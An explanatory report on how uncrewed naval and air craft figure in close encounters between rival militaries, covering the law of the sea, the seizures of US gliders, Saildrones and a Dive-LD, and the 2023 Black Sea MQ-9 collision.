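# How uncrewed naval and air systems should behave in close encounters with foreign forces

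## What is a close encounter, and what changes when no one is aboard?

Warships and military aircraft of rival states routinely operate in the same waters and airspace in peacetime. They watch and follow one another, and sometimes one tries to drive the other off. A close encounter occurs when two states' forces come near enough that one side's movement can endanger, obstruct or alarm the other. Most end with nothing worse than a terse radio exchange, but in April 2001 a Chinese fighter and a US Navy surveillance aircraft collided near the Chinese island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died.

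Both aircraft in that collision had crews, but a growing share of the craft that navies and air forces send out have no one aboard. These uncrewed craft include surface vessels (USVs), underwater vehicles (UUVs) and aerial vehicles (UAVs), and they range from gliders that two people can lift to vessels of well over 100 tonnes. The habits and rules that keep encounters from turning violent developed among crews, who can talk, hesitate and answer for what they did.

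### The course of an encounter

An encounter at sea usually begins near or beyond the horizon. A ship's radar shows a contact, or its receivers pick up the other ship's transmissions, and the watch works out the contact's course, speed and how close it will come. Merchant ships broadcast their name and position by transponder, but warships often switch theirs off, so the watch identifies them by silhouette, hull number, flag and type of radar. One side then hails the other, normally by voice on a common radio channel, to ask its intentions or tell it to leave. The usual reply is that the ship is operating lawfully in international waters. One ship may then shadow the other for hours or days, staying a few miles away. Any close manoeuvre takes minutes. The encounter ends when one ship turns away, leaves the area the other cares about, or hands over to a relief ship.

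In the air, the same stages take much less time. When a state detects an unknown aircraft approaching its airspace, it scrambles fighters, meaning that armed jets take off at short notice to identify the aircraft and fly alongside it.

Close manoeuvres take a few standard forms. In shouldering, a ship comes alongside another and leans its hull towards or against it to force it off course. Soviet warships did this to US ships in the 1980s, according to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, despite an agreement against dangerous manoeuvres that the two navies had made more than a decade earlier. A ship can also cross another's bow, which forces the other ship to slow or turn to avoid a collision. *China's air and maritime coercion*, a tracker kept by the Australian policy institute ASPI, records a Chinese destroyer doing this to an American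 one in the Taiwan Strait on 3 June 2023.

Aircraft make close passes. Air & Space Forces Magazine, drawing on Pentagon material, described a case over the East China Sea in which a Chinese fighter sped at a US aircraft and crossed under its nose, so the American pilot lost sight of it. The fighter then came back to within 15 feet to the side of the US aircraft and 10 feet below it. Pilots also release flares or chaff (clouds of metallic strips meant to confuse radar) in front of the other aircraft.

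Illuminating a ship or aircraft with fire-control radar involves no dangerous movement, but it alarms crews more than most manoeuvres do. A search radar sweeps across the sky, while a fire-control radar holds its beam on one target to guide a weapon to it. The targeted crew gets a warning and cannot know whether a missile will follow. Japan's Ministry of Defense (2026) reported that on 6 December 2025 a J-15 fighter from a Chinese aircraft carrier "intermittently illuminated" Japanese F-15s that were guarding against an intrusion into Japanese airspace. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) write in *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* that the Chinese jets locked their radars on the Japanese ones. The ministry's wording is less clear about whether there was a lock, which matters because a locked radar can guide a weapon.

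Coast guards and state-directed fishing fleets, which carry out much of the pressure in the South China Sea, also use other methods. In *As South China Sea confrontations ramp up*, Su Mon and Buenaventura (2026) used records from the conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED to count 56 cases of harassment there between 1 January 2025 and 27 May 2026. This category includes chasing, blocking, sirens, lasers, jamming and near-collisions. They also counted 16 confrontations, in which one side used means such as water cannon or tear gas or boarded the other's vessel, and three deliberate collisions.

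### Where encounters happen, and why surveillance causes so many

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea divides the sea into zones. A coastal state has sovereignty over its territorial sea, which reaches up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast, and over the air above it. Foreign ships may pass through if the passage is "innocent", which rules out spying and weapons practice, but foreign aircraft have no such right. In the exclusive economic zone (EEZ), which extends to 200 nautical miles from the coast, the coastal state controls fishing, oil and other resources. The high seas lie beyond the EEZ. International airspace begins at the outer edge of the territorial sea, so it covers the EEZ as well.

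States disagree about what a coastal state may regulate in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), between 12 and 200 miles from its coast. The United States and many other countries hold that it may regulate economic activity there but not foreign warships and military aircraft (Congressional Research Service, *China Primer*, 2026). China, Vietnam and some others hold that it may regulate both. EEZs make up about 30% of the world's oceans, so a great deal of naval activity takes place in them.

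Surveillance intensifies the dispute because it works best close to a coast and because the same aircraft and ships return week after week. China maintains that foreign militaries may not gather intelligence in its exclusive economic zone, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, while the United States sees no duty even to give notice. The coastal state therefore treats flights that the other side considers routine as trespass, and sends fighters or ships to contest them. *An Incomplete Report on US Military Activities in the South China Sea* (2026), by SCSPI, a Beijing think tank that objects to these flights on legal grounds, estimates that the US flew about 1,200 reconnaissance sorties over that sea in 2025, or more than three a day.

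The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Strategic Competition in South and East China Seas* (2025) says the EEZ dispute "appears to be at the heart of" US-Chinese incidents going back at least to 2001. Several of those incidents happened in the zone that China draws from its mainland coast, which no one contests, so settling who owns the islands of the South China Sea would not stop such incidents.

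### Hostile intent and escalation

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when a force may use weapons. They generally allow self-defence, and many forces' rules allow it before the other side has fired, if the commander judges that the other craft shows hostile intent, meaning it is about to attack. The commander has to judge this from the craft's behaviour. A craft that closes fast and ignores hails looks threatening, and more so if it switches on a fire-control radar. The judgement is difficult because forces also routinely do these things in peacetime to put pressure on each other.

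An encounter can escalate in two ways without either government wanting it. Accidental escalation starts with an unplanned event, such as a steering failure that makes one destroyer hit another. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act whose effect the actor did not foresee, as when a captain crosses a rival's bow to make a point and the rival opens fire. CNAS concedes that few major wars have begun by accident, but it worries that a misunderstanding between the United States and China could quickly get out of control because both fleets carry missiles and the side that strikes first gains a large advantage.

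### Remote operation and autonomy

A person steers a remotely operated craft over a data link. An autonomous craft chooses its own manoeuvres within limits that people set beforehand. Many craft can operate either way and switch during a mission.

The US Navy's Seahawk, a 145-ton USV with three hulls, is an example of autonomy within limits. According to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026), it can navigate with little human intervention, follow the international collision regulations (COLREGs) and steer around areas that its operators have marked as closed. Underwater craft usually need more autonomy than surface craft because radio hardly penetrates seawater, though *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare*, a study by García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom for the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that vehicles on a cable are the exceptions.

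A rival crew that meets an uncrewed craft cannot easily tell whether a remote pilot or a program is controlling it. Autonomy is mostly a matter of software, as CNAS points out in discussing weapons, so a remotely piloted vehicle and an autonomous one can look identical, even though the sensible way to behave towards each is different.

### What the missing crew changes

The most obvious change is that one side has no lives at stake. Navies buy uncrewed craft partly for this reason. Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026) quotes the US chief of naval operations praising a new class of USV that could be "placed at risk without placing Sailors at unnecessary risk". But a rival can also take more risks with a craft that has no one aboard. China took a US Navy underwater glider from near the survey ship *Bowditch* in 2016, Iran seized American Saildrone USVs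 in 2022, and a Russian fighter collided with a US MQ-9 UAV over the Black Sea in 2023. The two seizures would probably have gone differently with sailors aboard. Baker's *Caught in the Undertow* (2025) hypothesises that states may misjudge such situations, expecting an opponent to tolerate a low-level provocation and getting a much stronger response. The stakes are also often unequal, since the other side's craft may well have a crew.

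An uncrewed craft also has no one on board to answer a hail. A remotely operated vessel can relay the call to its operator, who may be on another continent, but a reply depends on the relay working and someone listening. An autonomous vessel needs software that recognises the call as meant for it and produces a useful answer. Crews also learn a lot about each other without speech. A pilot rocks the wings or points downwards, and a lookout sees whether the sailors on the other ship are manning a gun or leaning on the rail. An uncrewed craft gives none of these signs and may not register them. A commander who gets no answer has to decide whether the silence indicates a threat or only the lack of a radio operator.

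Controlling a craft over a data link also adds delay. If an operator flies a UAV through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, the picture travels some 72,000 km to reach the operator and the command travels as far back. This takes about half a second at the speed of light, before any processing or human reaction, and a jet closing at 200 metres a second covers nearly 100 metres in that time. Satellites in low orbit shorten the delay a great deal, but any link can fail, and a rival can jam it. Seahawk has alternative communication paths in case the main one drops out. A craft that loses its link falls back on its lost-link behaviour, which its makers programmed in advance, such as circling, stopping or heading home. The crew of a nearby ship may not be able to tell whether a USV has lost its link or its operator has just ordered a sharp turn.

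Many uncrewed vessels are also small. García García and colleagues found that most of those they reviewed displace 10 tonnes or less, that small ones can be harder to detect on radar, and that some can loiter just below the surface. Many USVs can exceed 40 knots. At that speed, a craft first spotted two nautical miles away arrives in three minutes, which leaves little time to hail it more than once. García García and colleagues also verified 43 attacks by uncrewed vessels between 2019 and 2024, at least 22 of them in 2024 alone. Nearly all took place in the Black Sea or the Red Sea, mostly as part of Russia's war in Ukraine and the Houthi attacks on shipping. They are therefore weak evidence of how often peacetime encounters turn violent, but they give a warship's crew reason to be nervous about a small, fast, silent contact.

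It may be unclear who owns the craft. A warship flies a flag and has a captain who can name the state it serves. Unidentified uncrewed vessels have washed ashore in Indonesia, Romania, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, and the same model of survey vehicle might belong to a university, an oil company or a navy. Uncrewed aircraft can also be hard to identify. On 11 November 2026, Japan scrambled fighters for two UAVs that flew between Taiwan and Yonaguni, the nearest Japanese island. Japan's Ministry of Defense identified one as a Chinese military BZK-005 but listed the other only as presumed Chinese in its notice, *中国機の動向について* (2026).

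The last difference is that a rival can probe programmed reactions, because software tends to respond to the same approach in the same way. Another navy can run at a USV from several angles and record how far off it turns and to which side. The results probably apply to every other USV running the same version. Training makes crews predictable as well, but a captain who has fallen for a trick once will be wary the next time, whereas a USV may need new software before it reacts differently. If a vessel always gives way to avoid a collision, a rival can herd it in a chosen direction. This is an inference from how such software works, not from recorded cases.

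### How many uncrewed craft, and how many encounters

States do not systematically report what uncrewed vessels they buy or build, so totals are partial. García García and colleagues identified 60 military development programmes in 17 countries from public material dated 2019 to 2024, but did not consider the list complete.

The US Navy has moved from testing USVs towards operating fleets of them. Seahawk left San Diego in late September 2026 with the *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier strike group, becoming the first USV to deploy with such a group. That month the navy also announced orders for 30 medium USVs, ten from each of three companies, at an average of $40 million each, with the first due before the end of fiscal 2027. Tests before the orders included how well the vessels navigate by the COLREGs. The longer-term goal is 150 uncrewed vessels alongside 350 crewed ships, and Galdorisi traces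 it through several successive plans in *A Concept of Operations for Achieving a Navy Fleet of 500 Ships*.

UAVs are further along, and *Large U.S. UAVs Increasingly Becoming the Mainstay for Close-in Reconnaissance Against China* (SCSPI, 2025) estimates that large ones now fly about 30% of US close-in reconnaissance missions against China. The think tank logged 231 sorties in the Western Pacific by one type, the US Navy's MQ-4C Triton, between 2020 and July 2025. It says its statistics are incomplete, and it has an interest in showing American activity as heavy, but the trend it describes is consistent with the US basing UAVs in Japan and Guam.

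Risky Chinese intercepts of US aircraft rose sharply, then became less common. In 2023 remarks carried by the 315th Airlift Wing of the US Air Force Reserve, Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, said Chinese forces had carried out more than 180 such intercepts in two years, more than in the decade before. ASPI, citing the Pentagon, reports the later decline, and a Chinese analyst in The Star's *As Five Eyes allies boost Taiwan Strait transits* (2026) says there have been few dangerous US-Chinese incidents since the two presidents met in late 2023. The two sides seldom agree on such things, so the decline is probably real.

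Japanese fighters, by contrast, scrambled 595 times in the year to March 2026, according to the ministry's *Annual Report on JASDF fighters scramble (FY2025)* (2026), and 442 times in the following six months alone, according to its half-year report, *２０２６年度上半期までの緊急発進実施状況について* (2026). The half-year figure was two-thirds higher than the 265 scrambles in the same months of 2025, but only back to about its 2022 level. AFP's *Japan jets scrambled at Chinese drones up threefold on-year* (2025) reported that Chinese UAVs accounted for 30 of the 704 scrambles in the year to March 2025, up from nine a year earlier.

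## What happened when states seized each other's uncrewed vessels, and was it lawful?

All the well-documented seizures of uncrewed vessels involve American craft. China took an underwater glider in 2016, and Iran took three Saildrone USVs in 2022 and a large UUV in 2026. The United States had the glider and the Saildrones back within about five days. Two weeks after capturing the UUV, Iran announced that it would copy the vehicle. By then the United States and Iran had been at war for months, and the wartime law on seizing an enemy's craft is almost the reverse of the peacetime law.

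### The glider near the *Bowditch*, December 2016

On 15 December 2016 USNS *Bowditch*, a US Navy survey ship with a civilian crew, was working in the South China Sea about 50 nautical miles from the Philippine coast, inside the Philippine EEZ. The ship was recovering two gliders, slow underwater craft that measure salinity, temperature and the speed of sound in water. Navies need this data because these properties determine how far sonar reaches. A Chinese navy rescue ship that had been following the *Bowditch* launched a boat and took one of the gliders. The Americans asked for it back by radio, but the Chinese ship left with it.

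The Pentagon demanded the glider's return and called it a "sovereign immune vessel of the United States", as Schmitt and Goddard (2017) recount in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*. Under sovereign immunity, other states may not board, search or seize a state's warships and certain other government craft.

China's defence ministry replied on 17 December that its sailors had found an unidentified device and picked it up to protect passing ships. The ministry said China had established that the device was American and would return it "in an appropriate manner". It also complained about US surveillance and military surveys in waters facing China. A foreign ministry spokeswoman later compared the episode to finding something in the street and having to examine it before giving it to the person who asks for it. The Chinese navy returned the glider about five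 days after taking it.

China's claim that the device was unidentified is hard to believe, since its mother ship was close by and asking for it back. The complaint about surveillance also does little to help China's case, because even on China's reading of EEZ rights, the Philippines was the state entitled to object. To object in its own right, China would have had to rely on its wider claims in the South China Sea, and five months earlier an international tribunal had rejected the most sweeping of them.

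### The Saildrones, August and September 2022

In 2022 the US Navy was watching shipping around the Arabian Peninsula with several Saildrone Explorers, wind-driven USVs about seven metres long that carry cameras and radar. In late August the *Shahid Baziar*, a support ship of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, got a line onto one in the Gulf and began towing it away, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz*. (The Guards' navy is separate from Iran's regular navy.) The US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians released the craft within hours.

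A few days later the frigate *Jamaran*, of the regular navy, lifted two Saildrones out of the Red Sea. Two American destroyers closed in, and the Iranians put both craft back in the water the next day. The US Navy said that both incidents took place in international waters and called the first unwarranted. Iranian state television gave much the same explanation as China had in 2016. It said the *Jamaran* had found abandoned spy vessels in a shipping lane and removed two to prevent an accident.

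### The Dive-LD, September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the Revolutionary Guards' navy announced that it had "trapped" an American uncrewed submarine at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian state media identified it as a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre UUV made by the Californian company Anduril. Sutton (2026), in *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model*, reached the same conclusion from a photograph by matching details such as the flood holes and a small transparent mast. Sutton suggested that the vehicle might have been gathering intelligence or hunting mines, but could not tell from the photograph what it was carrying.

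US Central Command confirmed the loss but said the underwater drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier while surveying regional waters "in support of ongoing operations". It said the drone was an older model that had neither collected sensitive data nor carried classified sonar or radar. Navy officials told Reuters that the malfunction had left it "dead in the water" (Stone and Jeans, 2026, *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*). If so, the Guards picked up a drone that had already broken down and did not trap it. The Iranian embassy in Ghana inadvertently supported the American version when it joked that the crew had picked the drone up like a plastic bottle in a fishing net.

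The legal zone is uncertain because "the entrance" could mean the narrowest part of the strait, where the territorial seas of Iran and Oman meet, or the waters outside it, which include EEZ. The Jerusalem Post's *US Dive-LD captured in Strait of Hormuz, IRGC claims*, a Reuters report, says the Pentagon did not address Iran's claims about the capture.

A second claim followed within a day, when Iran released a video that purported to show a Saildrone burning near the strait after an attack by the Guards. According to Barrett (2026), in *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV*, an American official replied, "All of our Saildrones are accounted for and fully operational." The denial is specific enough to make the Iranian claim doubtful, though "our" might not cover a craft that belonged to the manufacturer or to another country.

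*Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, said that the capture of the Dive-LD could expose American technology, navigation data and knowledge of the seabed. This contradicts Central Command's account, and each side has an obvious interest in its own version. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Stone and Jeans that Iranian engineers could certainly copy the mechanical systems but that the software has built-in defences. In the latest news of the craft, a Guards spokesman said on 22 September that reverse-engineering would begin, according to Press TV's *Iran to begin reverse-engineering captured US underwater drone* (2026).

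### Can a vessel without a crew be a warship?

The simplest argument that the peacetime seizures were unlawful would be that the craft were warships, because a warship's immunity is undisputed. Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship in terms that go back to a 1907 Hague convention. The ship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry external marks of its nationality, be under the command of a commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list, and have a crew under regular military discipline.

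An uncrewed vessel can meet the first half of this definition if it is marked as a naval vessel and listed in the navy's inventory, but the command and crew requirements in the second half are harder to meet. Schmitt and Goddard argue that "command" would have to be read broadly to cover remote control, and that the crew requirement, on a plain reading, excludes a vessel without one. They conclude that uncrewed vessels cannot currently be warships, even if they are ships. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA) uses much the same test in its definition of a ship.

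The US Navy reads the definition more loosely. Its 2022 handbook on the law of naval operations, which Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025) quote in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, lets the Navy designate an uncrewed craft as a United States Ship if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew mans it "by remote or other means". A USV that sailors steer over a data link plausibly has such a crew, but this is harder to argue for a UUV that runs submerged for days with nobody in contact with it.

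In peacetime, though, it matters little whether a USV is a warship, because the Convention gives government ships on non-commercial service essentially the same immunity. Schmitt and Goddard found only one provision on immunity that covers warships alone, Article 30, which lets a coastal state order a warship out of its territorial sea for breaking local rules. They doubt that this provision makes a practical difference. A navy can therefore stop claiming that its USV is a warship and lose almost no immunity, provided that the USV is a ship.

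### Is it a ship at all?

The Convention does not define "ship". It requires every ship to have a qualified master and officers, which Schmitt and Goddard take as a sign that the drafters had crewed vessels in mind. But they also note that the Convention was meant to create a comprehensive legal order for the sea, and that some uncrewed vessels are now large and capable enough that excluding them would defeat that purpose. In 2017 they considered any firm conclusion premature.

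Other treaties do not settle the matter because each defines ships for its own purpose. The 1973 convention on pollution from ships covers submersibles and floating platforms because it is meant to stop anything afloat from polluting. The collision regulations cover craft that can serve as transport on water, so it is debatable whether they cover a small sensor platform.

How states act can change how a treaty is interpreted, and the United States and its closest allies are moving towards treating uncrewed vessels as ships. A Canadian federal court ruled in 2002 that a craft can be a vessel with nobody aboard, and Britain registered 23 uncrewed craft as vessels in 2021. Fletcher and colleagues, most of them at the US Naval Postgraduate School, surveyed practice in Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They want the US Navy to assert that its uncrewed craft are vessels,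 but they concede that this practice is not yet common enough to be customary law. Customary law matters here because neither the United States nor Iran could hold the other to the Convention itself in 2022. The United States has never joined it, and Iran signed but did not ratify it.

### If it is only equipment

Even if an uncrewed vessel is not a ship, it can still be state property, which international law generally protects from the jurisdiction of other states. The US Navy's 2007 handbook apparently relied on this principle when it called USVs and UUVs on government service "sovereign immune craft", whatever the status of the platform that launched them. Schmitt and Goddard consider that position sound as long as the state owns the craft and uses it only for non-commercial purposes, but they describe the underlying principle as poorly understood.

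A German navy manual from 2002 takes the narrower view that an uncrewed craft shares the immunity of the ship that controls it. The two approaches give the same result for the 2016 glider, because the *Bowditch* was a government ship. They differ over the Saildrones, which stay at sea for months without a mother ship while people ashore supervise them. The German rule would give them no immunity, so a navy that relied on it would have to base any claim to immunity on ownership instead.

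The least protective position is that an uncrewed vessel is equipment with none of a ship's rights. Fletcher and colleagues warn that China and Iran could use this position to argue that the Convention does not protect such craft. It is a weak defence of seizure on the high seas or in an EEZ, because a navy has no general right to take another navy's equipment there. It is a stronger argument in the territorial sea, where a ship has the right of innocent passage and equipment does not. A ship in innocent passage also may not launch or pick up military devices.

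Even a UUV that counts as a ship must travel on the surface in the territorial sea and may not survey or gather intelligence there. The Convention allows the coastal state to take "necessary steps" against passage that is not innocent. The state would normally order a crewed warship to leave, but it cannot give a glider that order. The peacetime argument for seizure would therefore be strongest for a submerged craft collecting data within 12 nautical miles of a coast. By the American account, neither the 2016 case nor the 2022 cases fit that description.

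### Drifting craft

China and Iran both said they had removed a hazard. Neither publicly argued in these cases that uncrewed craft lack immunity. The hazard argument has some appeal, because a glider floating at the surface to transmit data looks much like debris, and a Saildrone has nobody aboard to warn ships away. A crew that finds such an object in a shipping lane can reasonably mark its position and warn others, and perhaps move it.

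A state that finds another state's broken-down uncrewed vessel is not entitled to keep it. The vessel still belongs to its owner, because property is abandoned only when the owner intends to give it up. The United States holds that its government craft remain its property until it expressly abandons them. Nor can the finder normally claim a reward, because the 1989 Salvage Convention does not apply to immune state vessels unless their own state decides that it should. Fletcher and colleagues argue that the law should treat an uncrewed vessel that loses communications or otherwise fails like a crewed vessel with the same failure. For example, a foreign navy could offer to tow a disabled destroyer but could not keep it.

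The hazard argument for seizing the craft was weak in 2016 and 2022 because the owner was close by or arrived soon after. It is stronger when nobody can tell whose craft it is. The Convention permits a warship to stop and check a ship on the high seas that it reasonably suspects of having no nationality, and the lack of markings on a USV gives grounds for that suspicion. Clear national markings and a way to contact the operator would make it harder for a navy to claim that it did not know what it had found.

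### Craft that belong to contractors

Navies do not own all the uncrewed vessels they use. In 2026 the US Navy awarded Saildrone a $16.3 million task order to extend the operations of its larger Voyager USVs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, Barrett reports. Under such arrangements, a company may own and operate the vessels while the navy pays for the information they collect.

US policy claims immunity for craft that a state owns *or* operates, as long as they are being used only for government non-commercial service at the time. A navy-owned USV controlled by a contractor meets this test, and so does a leased one controlled by sailors. The policy applies less clearly to a vessel that a company both owns and runs. The navy can argue that it operates the vessel through the company because it tells the company where to send it and what to watch. That argument weakens if the company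 makes the daily decisions, and it fails if the vessel is also gathering data to sell to a commercial customer. In 2022 the US Navy avoided the problem by describing the Saildrone in the Gulf as US government property.

Even without immunity, a contractor's vessel would have some legal protection from seizure. If it is a ship, its flag state has jurisdiction over it on the high seas, and foreign warships may board it only on a few grounds, such as piracy or lack of nationality. In a foreign EEZ, however, the coastal state can enforce its fishing and marine research rules against private vessels. A government that objects to military surveys could detain a contractor's USV by calling it an unlicensed research vessel.

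### Capture in war

Almost none of this protected the Dive-LD, because immunity does not apply between enemies in an international armed conflict. Schmitt and Goddard write that a state may attack an enemy's uncrewed craft or seize them as booty of war if they are military objectives. The conflict was clearly under way, since American forces had struck targets around the strait on 1 September, according to a report linked in *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (Ali and Brock, 2026). Central Command said the UUV was supporting operations. Iran was therefore probably entitled to take it and has no duty to return it, whichever side was right about the war.

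The Dive-LD's legal status affects how ownership passes to the capturing state. Enemy military equipment is booty and becomes that state's property at once. If the Dive-LD counts as a vessel but not as a warship, the rules on prize may apply instead, and a prize court would have to confirm the capture. Location could matter more than status, because a belligerent may not capture enemy vessels in neutral waters. If the Dive-LD was in Oman's territorial sea and Oman was neutral, Iran infringed Oman's rights.

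The line between peace and war can be unclear. Schmitt and Goddard quote a commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross that counts any difference between two states leading to the intervention of armed forces as an armed conflict, however short. Read literally, that might cover a navy boat taking another navy's glider. Neither government treated the *Bowditch* incident that way, and the United States had good reason not to, because China could have kept the glider under the law of war.

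### Why some came back

| Craft | US forces on the scene | Where the seizing force had it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider, December 2016 | Unarmed survey ship | Aboard a navy ship | Returned after about five days |
| Saildrone, August 2022 | Patrol ship and helicopter | Under tow | Released within hours |
| Two Saildrones, September 2022 | Two destroyers | On a frigate's deck | Released the next day |
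| Dive-LD, September 2026 | None reported | In Iran | Not returned as of 22 September |

In the peacetime cases, the strength of the legal claim does not explain how quickly the craft came back. The claim was strongest for the glider, a government craft with its government mother ship in sight, yet the glider took the longest to return. The Saildrones, whose status was more open to argument, came back as soon as American warships arrived. A court was unlikely to hear any of these disputes because China has opted out of compulsory settlement of disputes over military activities and the United States is not a party to the Convention. These cases support Baker's expectation that maritime law alone will not consistently deter or remedy such conduct.

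Reaching the craft in time seems to have mattered more. In 2022 American ships arrived while the Saildrones were still at sea, and the Iranian crews had to either give up the drones or confront warships over something of modest value. The *Bowditch* could not apply that kind of pressure, so the glider's return depended on diplomacy. China may also have decided that an unclassified instrument was not worth a long dispute, particularly after its technicians had a few days to examine it.

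War is the obvious explanation for the Dive-LD case, but an earlier case suggests it is not the only one. In 2011, when Iran and the United States were not at war, Iran captured an RQ-170, an American stealth UAV, and kept it even though President Obama publicly asked for it back. As with the Dive-LD, Iran had the RQ-170 on its own soil before the United States could do anything about it. The RQ-170 was also far more valuable than a Saildrone. There are too few cases to tell how much each of these factors mattered.

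The owner also has to want the craft back enough to take risks for it. Anduril's Dive-LD underwater drones cost about $2.5 million each, The Jerusalem Post reports, and retrieving a broken one would have meant sending a crew within reach of Iranian weapons. Trevithick writes in *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* (2026) that the drone was "designed to be risked in contested waters". Washington played down the loss, whereas in 2022 it had sent ships to get its craft back. A navy that buys cheap craft so that it can afford to lose them will probably let them go more often, even in peacetime, and a rival that notices will have less reason to return them.

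## What happens when an uncrewed aircraft is intercepted, and which rules apply?

Fighters often intercept uncrewed aircraft, and they usually observe the aircraft, fly alongside for a while and leave. A collision or a missile, however, usually destroys the aircraft, whereas a navy can lift another state's uncrewed vessel out of the water and return it. The rules for interceptions come largely from civil aviation and are designed for aircraft with a pilot who can see out of the cockpit.

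### The collision over the Black Sea, March 2023

On the morning of 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted a US Air Force MQ-9 Reaper flying at 25,000 feet over the Black Sea, southwest of Crimea. The Reaper is a slow, propeller-driven UAV with a 66-foot (20-metre) wingspan, steered by a crew on the ground. The United States was not fighting in Russia's year-old war with Ukraine, but its flights off the Ukrainian coast helped it gather intelligence on the invasion, according to Martinez (2023), in *Russian fighter collides with US drone, forced down close to Ukraine*. A US Air Force official told Martinez that the fighters made 19 close passes over at least 30 minutes and sprayed fuel on the Reaper during the last three or four passes.

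Two days later the US military released 42 seconds of edited video from the Reaper's camera. U.S. European Command's *Camera footage release* (2023) summarizes it second by second. A Su-27 approaches from behind, starts to release fuel and passes over the Reaper, which disrupts the picture. The propeller, at the Reaper's tail, is still intact. A Su-27 then approaches again, releasing fuel and coming closer. Seven seconds into this run it hits the Reaper, and the picture drops out for about a minute. When it returns, one propeller blade is visibly damaged.

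The operators regained contact and glided the Reaper into the sea some distance away. At a press briefing that day, recorded in Rev's *Pentagon Briefing With Press Secretary Pat Ryder Transcript* (2023), the Pentagon's spokesman said the damage had made the aircraft "unflyable and uncontrollable". He also said US forces had piloted it to the crash site, so it could presumably glide but not stay airborne. He knew of no radio contact between the two sides during the encounter.

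Russia denied any collision. Its defence ministry said the Reaper had been heading for the Russian border with its transponder off, inside an area that Russia had declared restricted for its "special military operation". The ministry's statement, carried in TASS's *US drone violates boundaries of airspace regime established for special operation* (2023), said the drone lost control after "abrupt maneuvering" and fell into the sea, and that the Russian jets neither fired nor touched it. The video picture failed at the moment of contact, but it shows the propeller whole before a close pass and bent afterwards, which is strong evidence for the American account. The evidence on the transponder is less clear, since Martinez's official said it was on and the aviation news site Key.Aero reported that it was off.

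The collision was probably an accident during deliberate harassment. NPR (2023) confirmed that US officials believed senior Russian officials had approved the harassment. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, said the interception and aggressive flying were intentional, but he was not sure whether the contact was. An Air Force official told The War Zone that the collision looked like "simple incompetence". A pilot who meant to destroy the Reaper could have fired at it from a safe distance. Hitting it "nearly caused both aircraft to crash", according to a US general quoted in U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023).

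There is little evidence that the Russian pilots took more risks because the Reaper had no one aboard. The Christian Science Monitor's *US drone-Russian jet collision swirls in debate* reports that Russian jets flew within 100 feet of the nose of a crewed B-52 bomber over the same sea in 2020. Martinez's official said Russian jets had also sprayed fuel at crewed aircraft before.

### The aftermath

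The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador, Anatoly Antonov, who asked reporters how the United States would react to a Russian drone close to San Francisco or New York. The next day the American and Russian defence ministers spoke by telephone for the first time in five months, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. Washington did not ask for an apology, according to the U.S. Department of Defense transcript *Pentagon Press Secretary Brig. Gen. Pat Ryder Holds an On-Camera Press Briefing*. In Rev's *Defense Secretary Austin and Gen. Milley Hold News Briefing* (2023), Milley said that "incidents happen" and that the two countries should investigate and move on.

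Russia gave the Su-27 pilots state awards within three days. The Moscow Times' *Russia Awards Fighter Jet Pilots Involved in U.S. Drone Skirmish* (2023) also cited a state media report that the wreck lay 850 to 900 metres deep, 60 km from Sevastopol. Milley had estimated the depth at 4,000 to 5,000 feet (1,200 to 1,500 metres) and thought there was little left to recover. The US Navy had no ships in the Black Sea, so it could not send any to the wreck, whereas in 2022 its destroyers had closed in on the Iranian frigate.

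American officials repeated that they would fly wherever international law allowed, but they also moved the flights. Sciutto (2023), in *New US drone routes over Black Sea 'definitely limit' intelligence gathering*, reported that US surveillance drones were flying higher and staying more than 40 nautical miles from the Ukrainian coast, when previously they could come within 12. One official said the new routes were meant to avoid "being too provocative". Another worried that it would be hard to return to the old ones. So the harassment, in which only a drone was lost, got Russia at least part of what it wanted for a while.

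In August 2023 the Russian defence ministry said that another MQ-9 had turned back from the Russian border as a Su-30 fighter approached, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's Defence Ministry intercepts US drone over Black Sea waters* (2023). The operators may have been avoiding a repeat of the March incident, or the aircraft may have reached the end of its patrol leg.

### The RQ-4 near the Strait of Hormuz, June 2019

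On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4, a high-altitude surveillance drone with the wingspan of an airliner. Tensions between Iran and the United States were high, but the two countries were not at war. A week earlier, Iran had fired at an MQ-9 and missed, according to The Iran Primer, a reference site run by the United States Institute of Peace.

The two governments agree on when the RQ-4 was shot down but not on where. U.S. Air Forces Central Command (2019) said it was 34 km from the nearest Iranian land and had never entered Iranian airspace. Fox News' *Tensions soar after Iran shoots down US drone* reported that Iran's foreign minister published a map putting it about eight miles offshore. The American position is about 12 km outside the 22 km limit of Iran's airspace, and the Iranian one is well inside it. An RQ-4 flies that distance between the two positions in two or three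 minutes.

No neutral body has determined where the aircraft was when it was hit. Iran said it had recovered parts of the aircraft from Iranian waters, but wreckage falling from high altitude can drift a long way, so the recovery is weak evidence of the aircraft's position.

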